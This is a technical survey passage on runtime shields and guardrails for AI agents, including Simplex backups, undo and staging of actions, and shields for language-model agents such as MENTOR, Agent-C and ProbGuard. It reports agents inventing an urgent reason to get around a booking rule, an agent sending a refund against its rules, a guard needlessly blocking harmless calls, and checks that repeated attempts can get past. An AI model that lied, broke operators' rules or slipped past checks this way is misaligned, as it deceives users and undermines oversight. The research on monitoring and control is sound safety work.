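Designers can avoid defining harm by enforcing a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If the booking agent may move customers only to direct flights on the same day, the ten-year-old never spends a night at a foreign airport, even though nobody thought of children. This is the best way to prevent harms that nobody wrote down, but it also stops the agent from offering a connection to an adult who would gladly accept one. Dalrymple and colleagues list other narrow conditions that they consider achievable, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. At the cautious extreme, they mention requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world, which would rule out booking flights.

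AI can help draft specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to propose them, criticise them and find cases where two candidates disagree. The half-used booking is such a case for the refund rule, and anyone at the airline who sees it will know which version is right. Ammann's version of Dalrymple's thesis includes plans for tools that bring up such edge cases and hidden assumptions and help people put their unwritten knowledge into words.

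This should work well against rules that somebody has formalised wrongly. It works less well when people do not know the right answer themselves, as in the dispute between Bob and the carmaker. The drafts also need checking. In Moon and Varshney's test, a model-written safety rule passed every check while protecting nothing, and Hong and colleagues had to discard medical rules that a model had invented for things the assistant's tools could not do. With thousands of candidate rules, the time people have to review them becomes the limit.

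Learning the specification from human choices would save some of that attention. But most kinds of data fit several accounts of what people want, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even an infinite amount of such data would not identify the right one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that training on preferences or written principles shifts the problem to the specification itself.

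*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore proposes treating readings of a specification as Bengio and colleagues treat theories of the world, blocking an action if it is too likely to violate any plausible reading. If "explicitly asks for compensation" could mean using the word or complaining about costs, the agent would have to wait for a request that satisfies both readings. As with theories, considering more readings makes the agent less useful, and a harm that none of them covers is still not blocked.

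The people affected may know of such harms. A parent could have told the airline about children who travel alone. In the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle through collective deliberation. Ammann wants methods for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining solutions that combine their preferences even when some information is missing. This is feasible for a power grid or a clinical trial, where the organisers can identify most of the people affected. An agent that does whatever its users ask affects different people with every task, so its specification would have to approach level 7.

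### Combining shields with uncertainty estimates

An agent built on a language model "typically has neither" the environment model nor the checkable specification that a shield needs, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for estimating how likely an agent is to be right. Whatever the agent has learned about its environment is implicit in the language model. People often want the agent's reasoning to be correct, but a designer generally can't state that as a condition on the state of the world. This describes a general-purpose assistant well, but it is less true of the booking agent, whose airline can supply both a database and a list of rules.

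Lin and colleagues propose combining a shield with an estimate of the agent's reliability. The shield would block dangers that designers can specify in advance, such as irreversible tool calls and actions beyond the agent's permissions. For everything else, the estimate would trigger softer measures, such as asking the user a question or handing the task to a person. The estimate comes with no formal guarantee, but the shield would limit the worst damage even when the estimate is wrong. Lin and colleagues found little existing work on this combination.

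Their own experiments show how unreliable such estimates can be. Two small language models attempted simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps and at each step stated how likely they were to succeed. Over the last ten steps, one model overestimated its chances by 42 percentage points and the other by 83. Counting the steps taken so far predicted failure better than either model's stated confidence. When a model made its first mistake, it was on average about 85% confident in the action, and after such a mistake it completed at most one task in ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, was also overconfident throughout a shorter question-answering test.

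Better estimates would catch more mistakes, but they measure whether the agent will complete its task, and an agent can do harm while completing its task. When the booking agent sends the ten-year-old to a foreign airport for the night, it has good reason to be confident because it found the seat it was asked to find.

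## What happens after an action is blocked

The environment keeps changing after a shield blocks an action. In the state (1, 2), the car will hit the wall even if the shield rejects everything its controller proposes. Sending no command is also an action, so it has to lead somewhere safe. A classical shield ensures this by keeping the agent in the winning region, but this works only when the model is small enough to solve in advance. A runtime gatekeeper relies on a backup controller instead.

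### A way out before every action

The idea of switching to a backup controller comes from the Simplex architecture, which control engineers introduced in the 1990s. A powerful but unverified controller runs the system, and a simpler one that engineers have proved safe takes over when the system nears an unsafe state. Proving the backup safe is often the hard part. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct way to construct a verified backup for nonlinear systems. Their version, which Dalrymple describes in ARIA's thesis, tolerates mistakes by the backup controller because a verifier checks each plan the controller produces.

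The system always holds a stored plan for staying safe. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this action and then brings the system to safety.
3. The verifier checks the plan against the world model. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails or time runs out, the stored plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first action of the stored plan and removes it from the plan. If only one action is left, the system keeps repeating it.

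Suppose the car is in (4, 2) and its controller proposes holding speed. The backup controller adds two rounds of braking, and the resulting plan would take the car through (2, 2) and (1, 1) to (1, 0), where it can stay forever. The verifier accepts this plan, and the car moves to (2, 2). The controller then proposes holding speed again, which would reduce the gap to 0. The verifier rejects this, so the car follows the previous step's plan and brakes, as it would have if the verifier had crashed.

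Call a plan permanently safe if the system stays within the specification while carrying it out and repeating its last action forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the system always holds such a plan:

- **Base case.** The system starts with a plan that is permanently safe from its initial state.
- **Inductive step.** Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe now. The verifier can replace it only with another permanently safe plan. After the system carries out the first action, the rest of the plan must be permanently safe from the new state, or the whole plan would not have been.

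The proof assumes that the verifier and the world model are correct, but it assumes nothing about either controller. It also needs a base case, which is a safe backup plan at the start. Robots at rest can stay where they are, and aircraft that cannot stop can start with a plan to fly in separate circles forever. A car that starts in (1, 2) has no such plan, so no verifier can keep it safe. Dalrymple's version requires only that the backup be "very likely" to succeed, so small risks can add up over many steps, as they do with the basic probabilistic shields.

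Because the verifier checks one plan at a time, it can handle far more variables than a grid can. In one simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft, described by 240 variables, flew towards each other across a circle. The backup controller, a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system, let two aircraft collide when used alone. With the verifier and stored plans, no two aircraft came closer than 1,500.5 feet, just above the required 1,500. The aircraft model was deterministic, so one simulation was enough to check each plan.

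### Choosing the replacement

A verifier that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but the aircraft would only circle. The system's usefulness depends on how often the backup takes over and what it does while in control.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, make the backup resemble the agent it replaces. They search for a short program that imitates a neural network, and a solver looks for a barrier certificate proving that the program is safe. For a pendulum that must stay upright, the program can be as simple as

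$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega,$$

where $\eta$ is the angle, $\omega$ the angular velocity and $a$ the push that counteracts them. If one formula cannot be proved safe from every starting position, the method adds others for the remaining positions. The network stays in control as long as the predicted next state lies inside the region that the certificate marks out. Otherwise the program chooses the action.

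The tests covered 15 control problems with 2 to 18 variables, each run 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The networks alone violated the specification in eight problems, and the shielded networks never did. The program's action replaced the network's in at most 2% of decisions. The shielded networks also reached a steady state faster than the program alone. For a cart balancing a pole, they took 681 steps instead of 1,913.

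Some interventions prevented nothing, including about a quarter of those in the oscillator problem, which had the most interventions. More complicated certificates can reduce interventions by marking out larger regions. In one test on the pendulum, they reduced interventions by about a quarter. But for a platoon of eight cars, the solver failed to find a certificate of that complexity within two hours.

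Replacing a blocked action with a safe one can also leave the agent stuck. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained a robot to cross a small grid, then added obstacles to its path. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" kept the robot safe but left it standing at the obstacle forever. Their predictive shield checks whether the robot's policy stays safe over the next few steps. If not, it simulates nearby routes using only safe moves and picks the most promising one. An error in the simulated rewards can make the route longer but can't cause a collision, because a separate check must approve each move.

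Another test used a map with a gate that opens at the third time step. The table gives the average length of the robot's route, where 1 is the shortest possible.

| Shield | New obstacles | Gate that opens late | Computing time per step, new obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | never arrives | 1.00 | not applicable |
| Predictive, horizon 0 | never arrives | 1.07 | not applicable |
| Predictive, horizon 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.15 s |
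| Predictive, horizon 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.76 s |

Stopping was the best response to the closed gate only because it soon opened. If it had stayed closed for several more steps, a detour would have been quicker.

With a language-model agent, the shield can let the agent choose the replacement. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that answers a blocked tool call with an error message listing the tools available at that point. This works if the shield's check is exact, but repeated attempts can defeat a statistical check. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a checker that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

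$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

If a check wrongly passes each unsafe action with 5% probability, independently of the others, an agent that proposes 50 unsafe actions has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, even if it isn't trying to get around the check. The remedy is to bound the probability that the set of permitted actions contains any unsafe action. The agent can then choose any action in the set, and a separately certified fallback takes over if the set is empty.

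### When refusing is not safe

A car or a robot can stop when an action is blocked, but a general-purpose agent has no equivalent fallback that works for every task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on a verified safe controller, which makes sense for physical machines. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt safety concepts such as Simplex to language-model agents.

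The obvious candidate is refusal, in which the agent takes no further action and tells the user. This is usually safe before a task begins, which gives the induction its base case, but it can cause harm once the task is under way. An agent moving a company's customer records to a new database may have switched off the old one before the shield blocks the next command. A medical agent may have cancelled a patient's old prescription but not yet issued the new one. In a negotiation, an agent that stops responding may let the other side's offer expire. Under ARIA's example specification, the resulting harm would count against the AI if nobody would have suffered it had the AI done nothing from the start.

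Designers of a narrow agent can prepare for blocked actions. For example, they can require an old prescription to stay valid until the new one exists, or write a standard message asking the other side for more time. A general-purpose agent would need a suitable backup for every task users might give it.

Black-box simplex gives proponents a partial answer. It doesn't require a trusted backup controller, so a language model could write a new recovery plan before each action. But the verifier would still have to predict what the plan does. It could do this for a plan to restore a database from a copy, but checking a plan to calm an angry customer would require a model of the customer.

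### Undoing actions

If the agent can undo everything it has done so far, undoing it can serve as the backup. In planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three requirements for restoring it exactly:

- There is a complete record of the earlier state.
- The agent can write that state back without anyone else's help.
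- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Deleting a message that someone has read fails the last requirement, however good the backup copy is.

The researchers rated 536 tools that agents can use. Their draft ratings put 115 in the least reversible class and 333 in the most reversible class, which includes tools that only read data. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the tools as less reversible.

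Undoing an action can itself do damage. In experiments, restoring an old copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. Merging the two versions kept those changes if they were in a different paragraph, but overlapping edits needed further attention. Removing a database table that the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had added later.

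Some actions can be undone only for a while, or only in part. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services provide an "undo" function for each operation and state its limits, such as a deadline. For example, a cloud service might let an agent cancel an operation but not refund the charge. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had one that could undo effects on the outside world.

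A gatekeeper may also be unable to tell whether an action is reversible. Suppose an agent wants to overwrite a file, which is safe only if a copy exists on a server that the gatekeeper can't inspect. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that it allows the action when there is no copy, and $\beta$ the chance that it refuses when there is one. Wan and colleagues prove that

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

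where $\delta$ measures how well the available evidence distinguishes the two cases, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If $\delta$ is 0 and the gatekeeper allows the action 90% of the time when a copy exists, it must also allow it at least 90% of the time when none does. The way out is an action that is safe in both cases, such as making a new copy first.

### Staging actions before they take effect

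Staging avoids the need to undo an action by delaying its effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent work on a temporary version of its files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks all the changes and messages together. It then either applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards everything.

Holding the agent's actions in a staging area makes refusal a safe backup again. Before the agent starts, there is nothing to discard. Each staged action leaves the real files and the outside world untouched, so the system can discard the work at any point before releasing it. By induction, refusal remains safe as long as every effect stays inside the staging area, assuming the delay itself does no harm.

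Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which a combination of steps led to a forbidden effect, such as posting a summary of logs that contained a password-like key. An unprotected agent caused the effect in all 45. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon addresses, so other tasks may be harder. In five separate tests of failed tasks, discarding the changes took about 4 milliseconds.

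The protection ends when the system releases the staged effects. Cordon cannot recall a message it has sent, and if it crashes while carrying out a command, a person may have to work out how far the command got. Staging can work for a database migration, which an agent can prepare entirely in private, but not for a negotiation, where the agent has to send a message and get a reply before it can continue.

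### Time to check and distance to safety

The verifier must finish before the next action is due. For seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, the check by Mehmood and colleagues took about 2 milliseconds. The F-16 system chose new commands every two seconds, and its simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. A single processor handling 15 aircraft in turn could therefore simulate only about seven seconds ahead for each one before the next decision. If the check needed longer, the stored plan would take over.

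In office work, an agent can usually wait a minute before sending an email, so a slow proof search matters less than it does in flight. But waiting is itself a backup action that has to be safe, and it isn't safe when an offer is about to expire or a patient's condition is getting worse.

Asking a person for approval takes time too. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded harmless tasks with a gate that required approval for any action it did not classify as exactly reversible. The gate would have interrupted the user 1,904 times, about as often as a simple rule that distinguished only reading from writing.

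Limited time for checking also limits what the agent may do. Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the verifier can check only plans that bring it to a stop within $T$ seconds. The car's speed must then stay below $8T$ metres per second, which is 29 km/h when $T$ is 1 and 86 km/h when $T$ is 3. Similarly, an office agent that must always be able to return to a safe state within ten tool calls may not start anything that would take more calls to stop safely.

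Checking further ahead permits more ambitious actions, but it also adds uncertainty. Jin and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step. By the third prediction step, it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of their map. If the shield blocks all of them, the agent may have no route left.

Designers can reduce this conflict by dividing a task into short stages that each end in a safe state. A database migration can move one table at a time and keep the old copy until the new one works, so the agent is never more than a few steps from a safe state. Some tasks contain a step that cannot be divided, such as signing a contract or giving a patient a drug. After such a step, the only safe plan may be to carry on, so the verifier has to check everything that follows before it allows the step.

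## Shields built so far for language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have put shields, or components much like them, in front of language models that book travel, process refunds, do simulated housework and operate computers. These systems are the closest thing to a test of whether shields can scale. They differ mainly in where the shield's model comes from. Some compile it from written rules and can guarantee that the agent follows those rules. Others learn it from data, so they can predict more of an action's effects but offer only a weak guarantee or none.

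### From a staff manual to a safety game

Companies already have written procedures for much of the work they want agents to do. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that turns these procedures into a shield.

The running example is a manual for booking business trips. The agent must check the distance before it books anything, and it may not book a flight if the distance is below 500 km. It may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and there is no economy seat. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

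Before any task begins, a language model translates the manual into formal rules. Rules about the order of events go into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. The rule about checking the distance becomes

$$\neg(\text{book train} \vee \text{book flight}) \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{check distance},$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ means that the left side must hold until the right side happens, if it ever does. Another formula, $\mathbf{F}(\text{train booked} \vee \text{flight booked})$, requires that some booking eventually succeed. Without it, an agent that never booked anything would comply perfectly. An ordinary shield cannot enforce "eventually", but an office task ends when the agent declares it finished, so MENTOR can reject that declaration while a duty is still open. Rules about arguments, such as the one on business class, go to a solver, which can handle names and numbers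 without listing every possible value.

A second language model uses the manual to write test cases with expected verdicts, and a program compares those verdicts with those of the formal rules. The models then revise whatever disagrees. Agreement at the end is evidence that the translation is right but does not prove it.

Next, a program compiles the temporal rules into a finite game between the agent, which picks a tool call, and the environment, which picks the result. Each state records what the rest of the task still has to satisfy. Solving the game identifies the unsafe and progressing calls in each state. Unsafe calls break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, while progressing calls bring an open duty closer to completion.

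The game needs structured input, but users and many tools produce ordinary text. A language model called the labeller turns the user's request into a record (Toronto, Chicago, business class, not urgent) and sorts each free-text tool result into one of a few categories, such as "500 km or more".

| Step | The agent proposes to | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | book a train | blocks the call and suggests checking the distance |
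| 2 | book a flight | blocks the call, since the distance is still unknown |
| 3 | check the distance | allows the call, which returns 700 km, so a flight is permitted |
| 4 | book a business-class flight | blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy |
| 5 | book an economy flight | allows the call, after which the agent may finish |

MENTOR's model stays small because it describes only the manual and the results that the tools may return, not aircraft, weather or travellers. MENTOR also tracks each route separately, so the states of different routes do not multiply, just as cars on separate roads need no joint shield. Because the model is so limited, the shield enforces a procedure without predicting its consequences. It would not check visas, for example, if the manual had no rule about them.

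MENTOR can deliver its verdicts as text, which the agent reads along with the tool's output. If the operator can access the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), MENTOR can also change them. It sets the probability of tokens that lead only to unsafe calls to zero. For a token $\tau$ that belongs to a progressing call, it replaces the probability $p(\tau)$ with

$$p(\tau) + \eta\, b_\tau$$

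and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The strength $\eta$ was 0.5 in the experiments, and the counter $b_\tau$ starts at 1 and grows with every step at which the agent passes the call over. Suppose the agent would choose a permitted but useless call with probability 0.9 and the booking with probability 0.1. The boost raises the booking's weight to 0.6, which is 40% of the new total of 1.5. If the agent passes it over twice, the weight rises to 1.6 and the probability to 64%.

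### How much MENTOR helped

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if the agent completed it and obeyed the manual in all five runs. The results cover two commercial models on one benchmark.

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, such as installing software | 47 | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
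| Treating patients, in a game setting | 43 | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Online retail | 57 | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline bookings | 44 | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so a gain as small as Haiku's in retail could be due to chance. Weak models gained the most. On a second benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 passed none of the banking or healthcare tasks by itself, but passed 76% and 85% of them, respectively, with MENTOR.

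Anand and colleagues left a third benchmark out of their main results because its scoring ignored the arguments of tool calls. In one of its domains, the agent looks up a patient's insurance and other details, then registers the patient. When Qwen3 ran without a shield, 68% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes included a registration that contradicted the lookups. None of the successful runs with MENTOR's text feedback did, because one of MENTOR's rules blocks such registrations.

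A classical shield never lets the agent violate the specification within its model, but agents with MENTOR failed many tasks. Part of the reason is the strict measure, which requires an agent to pass five runs in a row. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a $0.9^5$, or 59%, chance of doing that. The rest of the reason is that some failures come from the steps around the game, which no theorem covers.

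The translation can be wrong. When Claude Sonnet rather than Claude Opus 5 wrote the formal rules for the operations tasks, Qwen3's chance of passing three runs in a row fell from 64% to 34%. The labeller can also be wrong, in which case the game continues from the wrong state. For the patient tasks, the chance of passing three runs in a row was 80% with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, between 2% and 7% with five open-weight models that had no special training, and 68% with a small model trained to imitate GPT-4.1's labels.

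Finally, an agent whose action is blocked may never finish its task. In one task, the agent has to treat a patient with low magnesium and must check the food inventory before handing anything over. A Llama 3.1 agent tried to hand over milk without checking. MENTOR blocked the call and suggested checking the inventory, but the agent tried the milk again and ended without treating the patient. When MENTOR instead changed the model's token probabilities, the agent checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

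### Why agents repeat refused calls

Stalling is much more common with guards that only block calls. A refused call changes nothing in the environment, and the agent still has the same request and the same tools, so it may well choose the same call again.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, and DynaGuard, in which a language model judges each call. In a task much like the Toronto trip, AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs. It offered no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked nothing. DynaGuard once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because its judge wrongly ruled that each one needed the user's confirmation. The judge does not receive a record of the calls it has already blocked, so it kept giving the same explanation. On the operations tasks, Llama 3.1 proposed an average of 5 calls per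 task without a guard, 9 with MENTOR's text feedback and 18 with DynaGuard.

A refusal can also lead the agent to lie. The booking tool itself rejects business class unless the agent gives an urgent reason, and unshielded agents often responded by inventing one. MENTOR suggests an economy seat before the agent gets that far and checks any urgent reason against the user's original request.

Classical shields for learning agents avoid stalling by offering a list of safe actions. The car at the wall has at most three safe actions, but a tool call may have an unlimited number of possible arguments, so MENTOR uses its solver to find one permitted call and suggests it.

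*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which uses a solver to check each tool call as the model generates it. Developers write the rules in a small formal language. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate another. One rule lets a retail agent open an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the refund rule in its instructions but still tried to send a refund to a different account when a customer insisted. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a human.

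On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. It can reach 100% because it measures conformance against the same kind of formal rules it enforces, and it looks up facts such as an order's owner in the database instead of asking a language model to label them. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.2% of tasks while following the rules and GPT-5 completed 70.6%, both slightly more than without it.

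### A Markov chain learned from the agent's behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that learns how an agent's runs usually develop to try to warn when a permitted action is likely to lead to a bad outcome. Neither MENTOR nor Agent-C can give such warnings.

An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety. For a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for long with the stove on, the conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. The software then records runs of the agent and counts the transitions between states. From these counts it builds a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen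 with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so that transition gets a probability of about 17%.

ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to each transition that the expert considers possible, so that transitions missing from the data don't get a probability of zero. If a state occurred 30 times and has three possible successors, a successor that never followed it in the data still gets a probability of 1/33.

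At runtime, ProbGuard uses a model checker to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, given its current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The table shows the results for simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini.

| Response to predicted danger | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
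| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most accidents but also kept it from doing most of its work. With warnings, the agent completed far more, though about one run in seven was still unsafe.

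ProbGuard was also tested on a driving simulator whose controller is not a language model. It warned before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe drives, but some warnings came less than a second before the violation. At 0.7, most warnings came more than 13 seconds ahead, but every safe drive also set off an alarm.

Wang and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the predicted probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with confidence $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. The experiments used 30, so the guarantee does not apply to the results above. Even with enough runs, if the predicted probability is 0.9, the true one could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. The guarantee also requires that the chosen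 conditions capture everything in the past that affects the future. If the robot behaves differently after being interrupted, and no condition records interruptions, more data will not correct the resulting error.

Unlike a shield's world model, ProbGuard's chain also depends on the agent. Its probabilities describe what one agent tended to do in its recorded runs, whereas a safety game lets the agent choose any action, so the result holds for every agent. ProbGuard's method works with any kind of agent, but a new version of the agent, or one that an attacker has manipulated, may need a new chain. Even a warning from the monitor changes the behaviour that the chain describes.

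The abstraction is also small. Wang and colleagues measured the running time for up to 32 states, which is how many five yes-or-no conditions produce. Twenty conditions would produce about a million states, and the researchers name scalability as a key challenge.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what happens when people delete files or change settings, so it can serve as a world model without anyone defining states. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail for agents that operate computers, uses a language model in this way. In one of the paper's examples, an agent needs a newer version of Python for a project and installs it over the version the operating system uses. The project then runs, but other services break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

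For each proposed action, SafePred prompts a language model to describe the next screen and the likely effect on the rest of the task, and to list any safety policies that would be violated. If the risk is too high, SafePred sends the agent an explanation of the problem, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action. SafePred does not simulate the future step by step, because errors would accumulate and an attacker could interfere at any point.

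On OS-Harm, a benchmark for computer-using agents, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which GPT-4o followed the policies from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests web agents against prompt injection, compliance rose from 55% to 98%. Much of this improvement concerns immediate dangers. In the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the unguarded agent already complied 93% of the time, and adding a general safety reminder to its prompt raised this to 100%. The results are therefore weaker evidence for long-range prediction than for detecting attacks and helping the agent recover. Another language model judged whether the agent had followed the policies. SafePred has no formal guarantee.

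*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the delay of calling a large language model before every action by using a small neural network that takes about 25 milliseconds. The network compresses the history so far into a fixed-size latent state and predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. From this it calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over several steps, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link. The software blocks the action if the immediate score is too high and interrupts the agent if the combined evidence of danger is too strong.

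DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of recorded runs that gradually became dangerous. In tests with live agents, its safety rate was 72.9%, and the agents kept 90.4% of their usefulness. DreamGuard sets its thresholds using safe runs. If future safe runs resemble those, these thresholds limit how often it interrupts harmless work, but not how many hazards it misses. A sound abstraction would require any two situations with the same latent state to be equally safe, which nobody has shown.

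Other guardrails use predictions differently. SeerGuard predicts a phone's next screen, SafeMCP removes risky tools before the agent can use them, and JANUS trains the prediction and the safety judgement together.

### Whether the predictions make agents safer

A guardrail can improve safety without predicting anything correctly, for example by making the agent more hesitant. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of correct predictions from effects like this. They tested agents on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks under three conditions: without predictions, with a prediction tool the agents could consult, and with a gate that blocked any action predicted to be unsafe.

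The optional tool did little to improve safety. GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted it in the household tasks. In the digital tasks, the agents usually changed their action after consulting it, but the change made the outcome safer at most a fifth of the time.

The gate had more effect. The table gives safety and completion scores out of 100 for the digital tasks, and the share of household tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

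| Agent | Digital safety, no predictions | Digital safety, gate | Digital completion, no predictions | Digital completion, gate | Household, no predictions | Household, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

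The gate made all four agents safer in the digital tasks, but they usually completed less work. In the household tasks, it clearly helped only one of them. It used about six times as many tokens as an unguarded agent in the digital tasks and three times as many in the household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing the real explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to about 88.6 but lowered completion by 10 points. Reversing the predictions entirely raised the safety score to 90.1 and lowered completion to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a high safety score is poor evidence that a guardrail's world model is good unless the agent also completes its tasks.

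In another test, they tried each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment instead of using learned predictions. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the learned model. Knowing the exact result of the next action was not enough, because an action can pass every check and still leave the agent in a position where it later breaks a rule. The car at gap 3 is in the same situation when it accelerates to (1, 2), where it has not yet crashed. A shield that solves a safety game would catch this, but the learned predictors do not solve one, and several became much worse at recognising risks beyond the first step.

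### A safety filter over text

*From Refusal to Recovery* comes closest to carrying the safety game itself into a language model. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail called ReGuard on the theory of safety filters, the control engineers' version of a shield. The designer supplies a margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative when state $s$ is a failure. The value of a latent state $z$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe:

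$$V(z) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t).$$

The maximum is over all policies $\pi$. If the car's margin is its gap minus 1, state (1, 2) has a margin of 0 but a value of −1, because even a braking car ends up at a gap of 0. The states with a value of at least 0 therefore form the winning region.

Nobody can calculate this value exactly over all the texts an agent might read, so ReGuard learns it by trial and error in a simulator. A language model with a billion parameters estimates the value $Q(z,a)$ of taking action $a$ in latent state $z$. Training pushes the estimate towards

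$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\},$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the next states and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The second term is the smaller of the next margin and the best value achievable afterwards. If the estimate for the agent's proposed action is not positive, ReGuard replaces the action with the safest one it knows. Unlike a guard that simply refuses, it comes with its own backup controller.

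In a simulation where an agent reads a description of the road and chooses how to steer, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs when it did all the driving. A filter with direct access to the true positions did so in 85% of runs, and GPT-5, with little time to reason and no training for the task, in 40%. But of the proposed actions after which the recovery policy could not have prevented a failure, ReGuard classified 44% as safe, an error that a sound shield would never make. The theory applies to the exact value function and gives no bound on the error of the learned estimate.

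ReGuard also had to keep a shopping cart within a $50 budget by removing up to five items. It succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and GPT-4o did the same without special training.

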